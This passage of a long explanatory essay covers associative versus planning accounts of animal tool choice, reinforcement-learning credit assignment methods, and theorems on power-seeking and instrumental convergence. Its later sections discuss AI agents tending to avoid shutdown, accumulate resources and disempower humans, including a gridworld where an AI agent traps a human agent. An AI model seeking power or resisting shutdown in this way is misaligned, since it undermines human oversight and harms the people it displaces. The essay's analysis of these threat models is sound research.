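The model fitted the birds' behaviour less well in some places. The real ravens chose the stone more often than the simulated ones, and Lind suggests this may be because they had grown up handling objects. With the token, the error went the other way. The model gave almost no chance of a raven taking the lesser food in experiment 3, but the birds took it on 15 of 56 trials. This does not clearly favour planning, since a good planner should also have refused the food. The values of 6 and 2 assigned to the foods may simply have been poor guesses, because nobody had measured how much the birds preferred one food to the other.

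Lind's simulation fit the apes' fourth experiment worst. Mulcahy and Call had designed that experiment to rule out simple conditioning. Two new apes received food if they brought the hook back, without having to use it. If carrying the hook was just a rewarded habit, they should have done about as well as the apes in the third experiment, but they brought it on only 2 of 16 trials. Lind's simulated apes brought it more often. He argues that the connection between the hook and the food was harder to learn in this experiment because more time passed between picking up the hook and getting the food. He adds that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would improve the fit. Both points are reasonable, but the second adjusts the model after the result was known, and two apes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

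Lind simulated a single choice among four objects, where chance is 25 per cent, but Osvath and Persson describe the apes' task as a free selection, in which an animal could take several objects. This makes the comparison with chance rougher for the apes than for the ravens.

Lind argues only that we cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of both studies. The simulations show that a chain could produce most of the observed behaviour, but not that the animals used one.

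### The case for foresight

Kabadayi and Osvath anticipated part of this objection. They point out that the ravens chose correctly on all eight of their first trials, counting the stone and token tasks separately, so the birds can't have formed the habit during the tests. Luck alone would produce this result about once in 65,000 tries. But training had already given the stone and the token value, so the chain explanation also predicts correct first choices.

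They also argue that if the ravens valued the object only for itself, they should have chosen it equally often however long they had to wait for the reward. But their choices of the useful object rose from about 73 per cent in experiment 3 to 100 per cent in experiment 4, where there was no wait. This is good evidence against a fixed attraction to the object but weaker evidence against a chain, because the value in a chain changes with experience. Taking the stone from the tray led to a 15-minute wait in experiment 3 and straight to food in experiment 4. Lind's simulated ravens improved for this reason.

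Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees extensively to exchange an object for food, but the chimpanzees did not collect the object when the exchange was an hour away. Osvath and Persson argue that animals that simply gathered whatever had brought the most reward should have succeeded. But animals that could plan for an exchange should have succeeded too. Osvath and Persson later trained two chimpanzees and two orangutans and found that both species could manage a delayed exchange. In another token task, however, Bourjade, Call and colleagues, in *Bonobos and orangutans, but not chimpanzees, flexibly plan for the future*, credited only bonobos and orangutans with flexible planning. Because the results are mixed, chimpanzees' failures give little support to either side.

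The raven researchers have defended their interpretation twice. Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, answered earlier critics some months before Lind's simulations appeared. Osvath and Kabadayi (2019), in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time*, criticized a different theory, which divides thinking about time into two systems, and argued that its proponents had misdescribed the raven results.

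The 2018 reply, which Lind quotes, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that a learned chain meets this definition. It does not meet the stricter definition of Bush and colleagues, because the animal neither forms nor evaluates a sequence of future actions. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "planning" means, and more data from the same kind of test would not resolve that part.

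A better test would make every tool valuable but only one of them right for the occasion. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), a team that included both supporters and critics of animal planning, ran such a test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. They cite a study in which children under five chose at random between two valuable objects, although they remembered which problem they had seen. Animals might also pass the older tests, which offered only one valuable object, just by taking that object.

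The crows first learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. In the test, a crow saw one apparatus for a minute. Five minutes later it chose from the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it returned to the apparatus. The crows had practised this sequence only with the stick, so a bird that chose based on past reward would have taken the stick again. The test trials alternated between the stone's apparatus and the hook's. Three of the four crows chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth in 3, where chance would give 2.

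A single stored value for each tool cannot explain those three scores. A richer chain might explain them if the memory of the apparatus acted as part of the stimulus, since the birds had already learned which tool worked with which apparatus. Enquist and colleagues note that their equations can use pairs of successive stimuli, although learning then takes longer. Boeckle and colleagues consider an associative explanation unlikely but do not rule it out completely. They suggest that a future study remove or destroy the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. Even without that control, their result is better evidence of foresight than the raven study, though it comes from only three birds.

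### What a chain can and cannot do

A chain can produce ordered tool use. Some wild chimpanzees crack nuts in five steps: pick up a nut, place it on a stone, pick up a second stone, strike and eat. Enquist and colleagues estimate that a young chimpanzee has about 40 behaviours to try at each step, which makes roughly 100 million possible sequences. But their simulated chimpanzee became proficient in about 1,500 attempts, because most mistakes did not send it back to the start and it occasionally got a nut that its mother had already opened. The open nut gained value early, and then the steps leading to it did too. Skilled nut cracking then appeared within about 100 attempts. The values had been rising all along, although the change might look like sudden insight to an observer.

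Real animals, too, sometimes learn only if they start near the reward. Enquist and colleagues describe an experiment in which black rats failed to learn to strip pine cones for their seeds, even after three months, unless they received cones that were already partly open.

An animal can also combine actions it learned separately. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* describes an experiment in which Epstein and others taught pigeons, in separate sessions, to push a box and to climb on a box to peck a target resembling a banana. The pigeons later combined the two. A chain can explain this if a box under the target gained value during the climbing sessions, because pushing a box there is then rewarding in itself. The same mechanism applies to waiting for a larger reward and to choosing a tool that will be useful only later.

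The value of the next stimulus can also lead an animal away from food. Enquist and colleagues describe an experiment by Cronin in which pigeons pecked either a red or a green light. Red led to a yellow light, then blue, then food, while green led to blue, then yellow, then nothing. The pigeons chose green about 90 per cent of the time. Blue had gained value because it came just before food, and pecking green produced it immediately. When red led only to yellow and green only to blue, another group of pigeons chose red about 95 per cent of the time. The chain model reproduces the mistake if the simulated pigeon cannot tell an early blue light from a late one. The mistake is stronger evidence for a chain than most successes would be, because an animal that foresaw the whole sequence would have pecked red.

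The agent also needs new experience to update the chain when the world changes. If the key in the maze begins to open a second, richer chest, the key's value does not rise until the agent has used it there. If someone knocks a hole in the wall beside the locked door, the agent will keep fetching the key until it happens to walk through the hole.

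## How early actions get credit for late rewards

Value passes back along a learned chain of subgoals most easily when the subgoals are close together in time. If a key becomes useful only hundreds of steps after the agent picks it up, and the agent earns other rewards in the meantime, it may never learn that picking up the key helped it reach the treasure. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions were responsible for a reward. Long delays make it harder because distant rewards count for less and unrelated rewards add noise.

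### Distant rewards count for little

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5 per cent of its weight, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If fetching the key means giving up anything worth more than a twentieth of the treasure, training will favour leaving the key alone. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule of thumb that a reward's weight falls to about 37 per cent after 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps here. According to the paper, discounting means an agent can take account only of consequences within a small multiple of that time.

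OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, used a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, with which a reward 300 steps away keeps about 95 per cent of its weight. The program acted seven or eight times a second, so 6,300 steps is about 14 minutes of play. A game lasts around 45 minutes, so at the start, a win at the end keeps only about 4 per cent of its weight. This may be partly why Berner and colleagues found the extra rewards for things like collecting resources important for successful training.

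Designers usually discount because it reduces noise, even though not discounting would avoid the problem. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, describe discounting as a rule of thumb that gives an action more credit the sooner a reward follows it. This works well when consequences follow quickly, but picking up a key gets almost no credit if the reward comes late.

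### Other rewards hide the effect of the key

Suppose taking the key adds 1 to an agent's return, and unrelated rewards make the return vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 5. We can detect the key's effect by comparing the average return of *n* episodes with the key and *n* without it. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is 5 × √(2/*n*). For a difference of 1 to equal two standard errors, *n* must be 200, so the comparison takes 400 episodes. If an untrained agent picks up the key in only one episode in a hundred, the comparison takes about 10,000 episodes. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of episodes needed in either case.

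A training program does not run this comparison explicitly, but its updates suffer from the same noise. Hung and colleagues measure the quality of an update by its signal-to-noise ratio, which for the early actions is roughly

‖average update‖² / (*C* × variance of the rewards in between + variance without them),

where *C* does not depend on the rewards. When the rewards in between vary a lot, the ratio falls in proportion to their variance. Averaging over larger batches raises it again, at the cost of more experience. Subtracting an estimate of the state's value, as most policy-gradient programs do, helps less than one might hope. It removes only what was predictable when the agent acted, and the noise comes from what was not.

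### Credit for whatever came first

Training can also reinforce actions that achieved nothing, like the pointless loop in the first maze. This is because the most common rule credits every action before an outcome, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought something similar happened in pigeons. In 1948 he described eight hungry birds in cages where food appeared at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Six of them developed odd routines, which he called a sort of superstition. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when the food came and then did it more often, so it was more likely to be doing the same thing when food came again.

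In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment and recorded the birds' behaviour in more detail. Early in each interval between feedings the pigeons did various things, but as the food became due they mostly pecked, even if they had been doing something else when the first feedings came. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the birds were largely doing what pigeons naturally do when they expect food. If they were right, accidental reward explains much less than Skinner thought.

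Their reinterpretation is about pigeons, which have inborn feeding behaviour that a randomly initialized network lacks. Policy-gradient training does work the way Skinner supposed. For example, an agent might be able to pick up a useless stone in a game that gives a reward in half of all episodes regardless. Changes in the probability of taking the stone cancel on average, but in any one batch, the episodes with the stone will have gone slightly better or worse by luck. If they went better, the agent takes the stone more often, and later batches have no tendency to undo the change, because the stone makes no difference to the reward. Once the agent nearly always takes the stone, it also has little experience of leaving it. Discounting would discourage taking the stone, as it did the loop, only if picking it up took extra steps.

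An agent that reliably collects an object has therefore not necessarily learned anything true about what the object does.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

A better rule would give an action credit only if the reward was less likely without it. Meulemans and colleagues turn this idea into a number, the contribution of action *a* in state *s* to a later reward *u*:

*w*(*s*, *a*, *u*) = *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*) / π(*a* | *s*) − 1.

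Here π(*a* | *s*) is how often the policy takes the action in that state, and *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*) is how often it took the action in the cases where the reward followed.

Suppose the agent takes the key in 10 per cent of episodes and can reach the treasure only with the key. Whenever it reached the treasure, it had taken the key, so the key's contribution to that reward is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. Leaving the key has a contribution of −1. The agent also eats apples along the way. When it ate an apple, it had taken the key in the usual 10 per cent of cases, so the key's contribution to that reward is 0.1/0.1 − 1 = 0. Training multiplies each reward by the action's contribution to it, so the apples no longer affect the credit for the key, however much their number varies. The useless stone would also get zero, as would the key if the door were always open.

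This calculation still compares averages over many episodes. A stricter version keeps every chance event in one episode fixed and changes only the action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that existing model-free methods could not do this and proposes a model-free way to approximate it.

### A key, some apples and a door

Key-to-door tasks combine a long delay with distracting rewards. In the version by Hung and colleagues, the agent sees a simulated world in first person. In the first phase it can pick up a key, which earns it nothing at the time. In the second phase it collects apples worth five points each, and the number of apples varies at random. In the third phase it faces a locked door with a reward behind it, and it can get the reward only if it picked up the key. It does not have to remember the key at that point, because walking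 towards the door is always the best move.

Their method, temporal value transport, uses the agent's memory to skip over the apples. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the agent stores a compressed record of what it saw and did.
2. When it needs to predict the rewards to come, it can search these records. At the door, the prediction depends on whether it has the key, so the agent learns to retrieve the records from the first phase.
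3. Whenever it retrieves a record strongly enough, the training program takes the value that the agent now predicts and adds a share of it to the reward at the remembered moment.
4. The ordinary policy update then treats this share as if the agent had earned it when it picked up the key.

At first the agent picks up the key only by accident, in a few episodes. Those episodes are enough for it to learn what to look up at the door, and the look-ups then send value back to the key. The trained agent picked up the key reliably, while none of the comparison agents did. In the first phase, the variance of the returns used for training was nearly a hundred times smaller than that of the ordinary undiscounted returns.

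When the apple rewards varied little, a simpler agent without the searchable memory also learned the task as long as it did not discount future rewards, so memory alone was not the main reason for this success. The simpler agent's performance fell steadily as the apple rewards became more variable.

The method also worked in a longer task where the agent had to fetch a key, collect apples, open a door to see a coloured square, collect more apples, and then choose the matching square. The predicted value rose both at the key and when the agent first saw the coloured square. In another variant, the agent lost 20 points if it took no key, 10 if it took the blue key and 1 if it took the red one. It learned to solve this too, so a resource can gain value by preventing a larger loss.

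However, temporal value transport gives credit to the moments the agent recalls, which may not be the ones that caused the reward. Hung and colleagues call it a heuristic and warn that irrelevant memory look-ups can send value to the wrong moments. On ordinary tasks without long delays, the agent did about as well with the method as without it in many cases, and slightly worse in one.

### Turning one late reward into many early ones

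*RUDDER* (2018), by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a network to predict the return of a whole episode and then divides the predicted return among the individual steps, according to a summary in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). If the prediction jumps from 0.1 to 1 when the agent picks up the key, that step receives a reward of 0.9. Opening the door then adds little, because the prediction already accounts for it. The total reward stays about the same, but most of it now arrives when the agent picks up the key.

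In one comparison on a task with delayed rewards, RUDDER's learning time stayed about level as the delay grew from 10 to 50 steps. A method that learned from complete returns took about three times as long as RUDDER at a delay of 10 and about 19 times as long at 50. The result depends on how well the network predicts the return, and an event can predict the return without causing it. If agents that fetch the key usually touch a stone first, the prediction may already rise when they touch the stone.

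### When the key gets credit for the apples

Meulemans and colleagues tested their own method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), on a simplified, one-dimensional key-to-door task. The agent can pick up a key in the first step, then meets apples of varying value, and at the end opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. They compared COCOA with several methods, including Hindsight Credit Assignment (HCA) (Harutyunyan et al., 2019).

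HCA also looks back from later events, but it measures how much an action contributed to reaching a later state, not a reward. This is a serious weakness because the state includes whether the agent holds the key. An agent that eats an apple while holding the key is in a state it could have reached only by taking the key, so HCA wrongly credits taking the key for the apple's reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in an environment where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, their simplified version of HCA is identical to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and so just as noisy.

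With 100 steps between the key and the door and exact contributions calculated by the researchers, COCOA solved the task almost immediately. HCA did barely better than REINFORCE, and neither learned to take the key consistently in the available episodes. COCOA kept its lead when neural networks learned the contributions from experience. As the researchers lengthened the delay, COCOA still collected a fairly stable share of the treasure, while the other methods collected less.

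One version of COCOA identified rewards only by their size. When the researchers gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, this version could no longer distinguish the two and performed noticeably worse. A second version learned to recognize the object that gave the reward and performed well.

### Remembering is not the same as assigning credit

Modern networks can handle very long sequences, but remembering early events is a separate ability from assigning credit for late rewards, so a larger or better memory does not necessarily solve the problem. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) tests the two abilities separately. It defines a task's credit assignment length as roughly how many steps of future reward one must add up before the best action has a higher total than the others. In a key-to-door task, this is the full length of the episode,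 although the agent needs little memory.

Two versions of a T-shaped maze differ in where the agent learns which of two goals is correct. In the passive version, the agent sees the answer at the start and must remember it until the end of a long corridor. In the active version, the information is one step to the left of the start, away from the corridor. The agent must first learn to take that step, which helps only when it reaches the junction.

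Agents with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, solved the passive maze even when they had to remember the answer for 1,500 steps. They failed the active maze at a length of just 250. They still reached the junction, which rules out a failure to explore the corridor. In a key-to-door task, agents with either a transformer or an older kind of recurrent network also struggled at 250 steps.

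Transformers helped at delays of around 100 steps, and adding layers helped further at those delays but not at longer ones. Ni and colleagues used small networks and at most ten million steps of training, so much larger systems might do better. Their results do show that an agent can remember an event well without having learned to bring it about.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

Later research has improved on these methods, but no single method works best everywhere. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found that COCOA still credits each action with the reward immediately after it, even if that reward is pure chance. They showed this in a task modelled on deciding whether to take an umbrella in the morning. Only the first of 50 steps matters, and it changes the final reward by 0.04. The sum of the random rewards in between has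 a standard deviation of about 0.7. By the calculation used above for the key, it would take about 2,450 episodes with each choice to see the effect of the first step. Their corrected method, R-HCA, also applies the hindsight comparison to immediate rewards, and it learned much faster than COCOA even when both had perfect hindsight.

Another experiment varied the delay and the noise separately in a game where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit. In the hardest setting, only the first four moves had any effect, and each later step brought a random reward of +1.5 or −1.5. The hindsight method R-HCA did well there, while a standard actor-critic method, which relies on a learned value estimate, failed almost entirely. When the random rewards were reduced to 0.5 in size, the standard method was the best at nearly all delays. It was also far ahead in the game Lunar Lander, where informative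 rewards follow quickly. Another drawback of hindsight methods is that the model they use to assign credit must keep learning as the policy changes.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) consider how to share credit when several actions were necessary. They replay an episode with different sets of actions replaced and average each action's effect over those sets. If getting the treasure requires both taking the key and opening the door, and replacing either action leads to failure, each action gets half the credit. Their method learned faster than earlier ones on small test problems, including one that separates skill from luck. In that problem, the first choice leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. They report that no prominent earlier method assigned credit fully correctly. But for an agent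 that acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so the claim that the first choice deserves more credit on the skill branch depends partly on their criteria for correct credit.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) develop the stricter form of counterfactual credit by training a model to edit a recorded episode instead of simulating a new one. Suppose an agent took the key and ended with 37 points. An ordinary model would simulate another run without the key, with different apples, and might get 31 or 42. A counterfactual model would keep the same apples and remove only the key and the treasure, giving 36. If the model is accurate, a single episode is enough to show that taking the key added 1 point. Kim and colleagues find that counterfactual models are easier to learn than ordinary ones when the effects of actions are more predictable than the rest of the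 environment.

Other researchers use language models to judge which steps mattered. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a one-dimensional key-and-door corridor small enough to calculate the exact value of every action. A language model has been trained on text about keys and doors, so it may need far less experience of them than an untrained network does. Credit assignment is also a problem in training language models to carry out long tasks. *TAMTRL* (2026) says that current solutions, such as separate value networks, models that grade intermediate steps and repeated simulations from each step, tend to be complex or to depend on external models. *SpikeCredit* (2026) still calls sparse rewards a fundamental challenge, particularly over long periods.

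### What an agent has learned when it takes the key

An agent that succeeds in a key-to-door task has learned that taking the key leads to reward. This is more than superstition, at least when the learning method separates the key's effect from luck. But success does not show that the agent plans. The key always opens the door, so, as in the first maze, a habit would earn the same score.

The counterfactual calculations do not settle the matter either, because the training program performs them and the policy may not. COCOA uses its model to work back from rewards and calculate how to change the policy, but the agent does not have to consult that model when it later fetches a key. Kim and colleagues also use their counterfactual model to improve the policy. A network trained in these ways could still learn a simple response to the sight of a key.

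Hung and colleagues found that, in the first phase, their trained agent's value estimate was most sensitive to the part of the image that showed the key. This is consistent with the key having acquired value for the agent, but it does not show whether the agent also represented the door. The researchers count temporal value transport among methods that seem less model-based than human thinking.

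## Why one resource can serve many goals

In the tasks described so far, a key opened one door and led to one reward, but many resources have more than one use. Wood can be used to build a bridge, a fence or a fire, so an agent may benefit from gathering it before knowing which of these it will need.

### A tool with three possible uses

Suppose each episode has one of three equally likely goals, A, B or C, and reaching it pays 1. The agent can reach A without help but needs a tool for B and C. Taking the tool costs 0.2, and the agent passes it only once. Without discounting, the choices have these values:

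| What the agent knows when it passes the tool | Taking it | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the goal | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| The goal is A | 0.8 | 1 |
| The goal is B or C | 0.8 | 0 |

With the tool, the agent can reach any goal, so it always ends up with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it leaves the tool behind without knowing the goal, it succeeds one time in three.

An agent has learned a general preference for the tool if it takes it both when it has no information about the goal and when it is told the goal is A. If it takes the tool only in the first case, its choice depends on how useful the tool is. Hints that leave some uncertainty about the goal allow a finer comparison. If a hint gives A a probability of *p*, leaving the tool is worth *p*, so the agent should take it only while *p* is below 0.8. With no hint, the agent should accept a penalty of up to 0.67 to take the tool.

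None of this requires planning. During training, the agent always receives a reward of 1 when it holds the tool, but only a third of the time when it walks past. The value it stores for holding the tool is therefore an average over the goals and doesn't represent any one of them. If some training episodes announce the goal in advance, the network can also learn a separate value for each announcement. The agent will then leave the tool when it sees "A", without predicting anything. An agent that never saw an announcement in training can't have learned this, so it may well take the tool even when the goal is A. That would be poor evidence that it wants the tool for its own sake.

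Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), studies a general version of the first row as a game between a human and an AI system. The system starts without knowing its objective, which the human communicates later. It solves the game by maximizing its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives.

The thesis also tests a training method that rewards an agent for its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to achieve auxiliary goals. In small gridworlds, the agents became cautious and kept their options open, even when the auxiliary goals were random. However, these agents had a task from the start and the penalty gave them a direct reason to preserve options, so the result does not show that agents develop this preference without being rewarded for it.

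### Power as an average over goals

The value of the tool depends on a particular list of goals. To compare situations more generally, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over *R* of [*V*ₘₐₓ(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and *V*ₘₐₓ(*s*, *R*) is the return that the best possible policy for *R* earns from state *s*. The user of the formula chooses the distribution of reward functions to average over. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent receives the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining sum into a weighted average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

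For example, suppose every state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. In a state the agent can never leave, its power is 1/2, the average of one reward. If it can move to any of three rooms and stay there, its power is 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards. If the rooms are A, B and C and the tool opens two of them, taking the tool raises the agent's power from 1/2 to 3/4. The formula does not include any penalty for getting the tool, which would have to appear as a low reward on the way to it.

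Which state has the most power depends heavily on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains a single reward function, and that function gives reward only in the dead end, then the dead end has the most power.

The formula also assumes perfect play, which Turner and colleagues admit can give odd results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore offer a variant that counts only what the agent knows how to do. In their example, one junction leads to two final states that any agent will soon find. Another leads to three, but reaching two of them requires one particular action each, out of an astronomically large number. With the random rewards used above, the original formula gives the second junction more power, 3/4 against 2/3. Under the variant, an agent that has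 not found the two rare actions has a power of only 1/2 there. By the same measure, a tool adds nothing to the power of an agent that has not learned to use it.

### What the theorem proves

Suppose an agent faces two one-way doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a choice between rooms B and C. The agent stays forever in the room it ends up in and cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the rooms, and four of them put the largest reward behind the right door.

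The proof of the general result works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the left door the better choice, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes the right door better. Every reward function of the first kind therefore has a partner of the second kind, so the left door can never be the better choice for a majority of reward functions, whatever the rewards are. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean most of the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states, not most of the goals that an engineer might plausibly choose.

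One version of the result holds for every discount factor. An action tends to be optimal if the possible futures after it include a relabelled copy of all the possible futures after the alternative, and if the agent can reach the states in those futures only through the two actions. Few environments are that symmetrical. A second version, for agents that maximize long-run average reward, applies much more widely because it compares only the final states or repeating cycles in which the agent can end up. Optimal behavior tends to lead to the larger collection of these outcomes if it contains a copy of the smaller one.

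Such an agent therefore tends not to end up in any one terminal state when it has several alternatives. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the game Pac-Man. If we keep the rules but replace the score with other reward functions, most of them still favour staying alive over dying at once, because death leads to a single "game over" state.

The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states and actions, where the agent sees the full state. Chance events are allowed. Turner and colleagues warn that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They extrapolate from their results to conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, but they do not prove it.

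An agent that does not know its goal is also different from a population of agents that each know theirs, though the two are easy to confuse. Power measures how well an agent can expect to do if it learns its goal after reaching a state. The theorems about optimal actions compare how many reward functions make each action optimal, and each optimal policy already suits its own reward function. The two measures can favour different actions. If A had a probability of 60 per cent in the tool example, an agent ignorant of its goal should still take the tool, because its expected return would be 0.8 with the tool and 0.6 without it, but 60 per cent of informed agents should leave it. Turner and colleagues construct a similar case in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only one in three, because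 going to the state with more power is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorem helps explain why the same object may be worth taking under many different rewards. It implies nothing about how a trained network represents a resource, because a policy is optimal if it earns the highest possible return, however it chooses its actions.

Turner later extended the results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. He argues that useful training processes often have this property. The extension weakens the objection that no trained agent is optimal, but it still concerns which outcomes a procedure selects, not what happens inside the network.

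### Power in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, the last of three posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) calculated power in small gridworlds by drawing random reward functions, finding the best policy for each and averaging the results. An algorithm computed these policies with full knowledge of the maze, so no neural network had to discover a resource by trial and error.

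In a single-agent maze, a short-sighted agent had the most power at nearby junctions, while a far-sighted agent's power was concentrated in a few central cells. This fits the intuition that a good position keeps many destinations close.

The researchers then added a second agent. One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI system. The procedure has three stages:

1. Draw a reward function for H and find its best policy in a fixed environment.
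2. Freeze that policy, draw an independent reward function for A, and find A's best policy against the frozen H.
3. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average how well each agent does from every combination of positions.

The maze had 31 cells, so there were 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of positions for the two agents. H had the most power when it stood at a junction and A was in a dead end. A's power depended mainly on its own position. Across the combinations, the two agents' power was negatively correlated, although their rewards were unrelated. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

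In this version, the agents could pass through each other. When the researchers forbade them to share a cell, leaving 930 combinations of positions, the effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked. Short-sighted agents both had less power when they were next to each other, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart and weakened the negative correlation. With far-sighted agents, the negative correlation became stronger. A had the most power where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. Harris reports that signs of this blocking option appeared rather abruptly as the discount factor rose, but did not publish the data.

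The conflict between the agents is partly due to the experiment's design. H learned its policy before A was optimized and could not adapt afterwards, so its "power" measures how well an outdated policy performs, not the best H could do. Each reward was also tied to a combination of both agents' positions, so H faced a completely new set of rewards whenever A moved. That may also be why A gained so much from trapping H, which gave it more control over which combinations came up. Harris describes the conclusions as based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The examples show that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict over useful positions, but not how often trained agents would.

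### What the theorem predicts about real agents

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Its best-known advocates are the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose usual examples are surviving and acquiring resources. The idea plays a large part in arguments that advanced AI might try to take power from humans.

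Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the idea a qualified defence. His agents maximize expected utility in a finite tree of decisions and chance events, and he assumes almost nothing about their goals except that no outcome is favoured in advance. In his simplest sense, an agent gains power when it can bring about everything it could before and something more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the extra power, and is practically certain to choose it if its range of possible results grows in every direction.

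A free tool passes the simpler test, but a tool priced at 0.2 fails it because the agent can no longer reach A without paying. Tarsney concedes that most real choices involve such trade-offs, so he also considers looser definitions, which compare the sizes of two ranges even when they contain different outcomes. But he proves that no definition can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

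His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. The first lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first, which guarantees success, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which kind of control is more useful therefore depends on the goals the agent is likely to have.

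Tarsney argues that the thesis is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that power unless they had to give up too much to get it or were already doing very well. The thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

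Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

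This example does not carry over directly to a simple game-playing agent, which has no such scruples unless its training rewarded them. But a simple agent may also fail to pursue a useful tool, because it never stumbles on it or because its training fails to credit the tool for its contribution to reward.

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, then move to resource accumulation with little argument. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. A defender can partly answer with Tarsney's results, which lend some support to acquiring all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power. But Tarsney calls that connection tenuous, because it assumes that the resource helps with every possible end.

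Thorstad also objects with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", an inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Then either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all these states as nearly equivalent, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

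A defender could reply that Dreamland is no fix for any particular agent, since one whose reward lies outside has no reason to enter, however many shuffled versions of its reward would send it there. But the same objection applies to the original argument, because a majority of shuffled rewards does not tell us what a particular agent will do. A defender could instead count only the outcomes that agents' goals distinguish, but that requires knowing something about those goals.

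Thorstad develops this point with an example. He values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show that he could easily have become one. Upbringing and learning make some values much more likely than others, and he expects the same to hold for intelligent agents with reasonably good training. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Tarsney observes that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not claim that the goals of future AI systems will be random.

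Much of this dispute concerns agents whose goals nobody knows. When researchers train an agent on many goals, however, they choose the goals and how often each one appears, so they can calculate whether a tool is worth getting without counting shuffled rewards. In the tool example, the probability of one in three describes the training episodes. The calculation shows what training should favour, but the trained agent may have learned either to take the tool whenever it sees one or to take it only when it is likely to be useful.

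## How to test what an agent takes a resource for

An agent's training score may not show why it takes a tool. Experimenters can learn more from interventions, in which they change the environment or the agent's network and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Four changes to the maze

In the original maze, the agent always needs the key to open the door, and the chest always gives a reward. Four changes to the maze each break a different part of this pattern.

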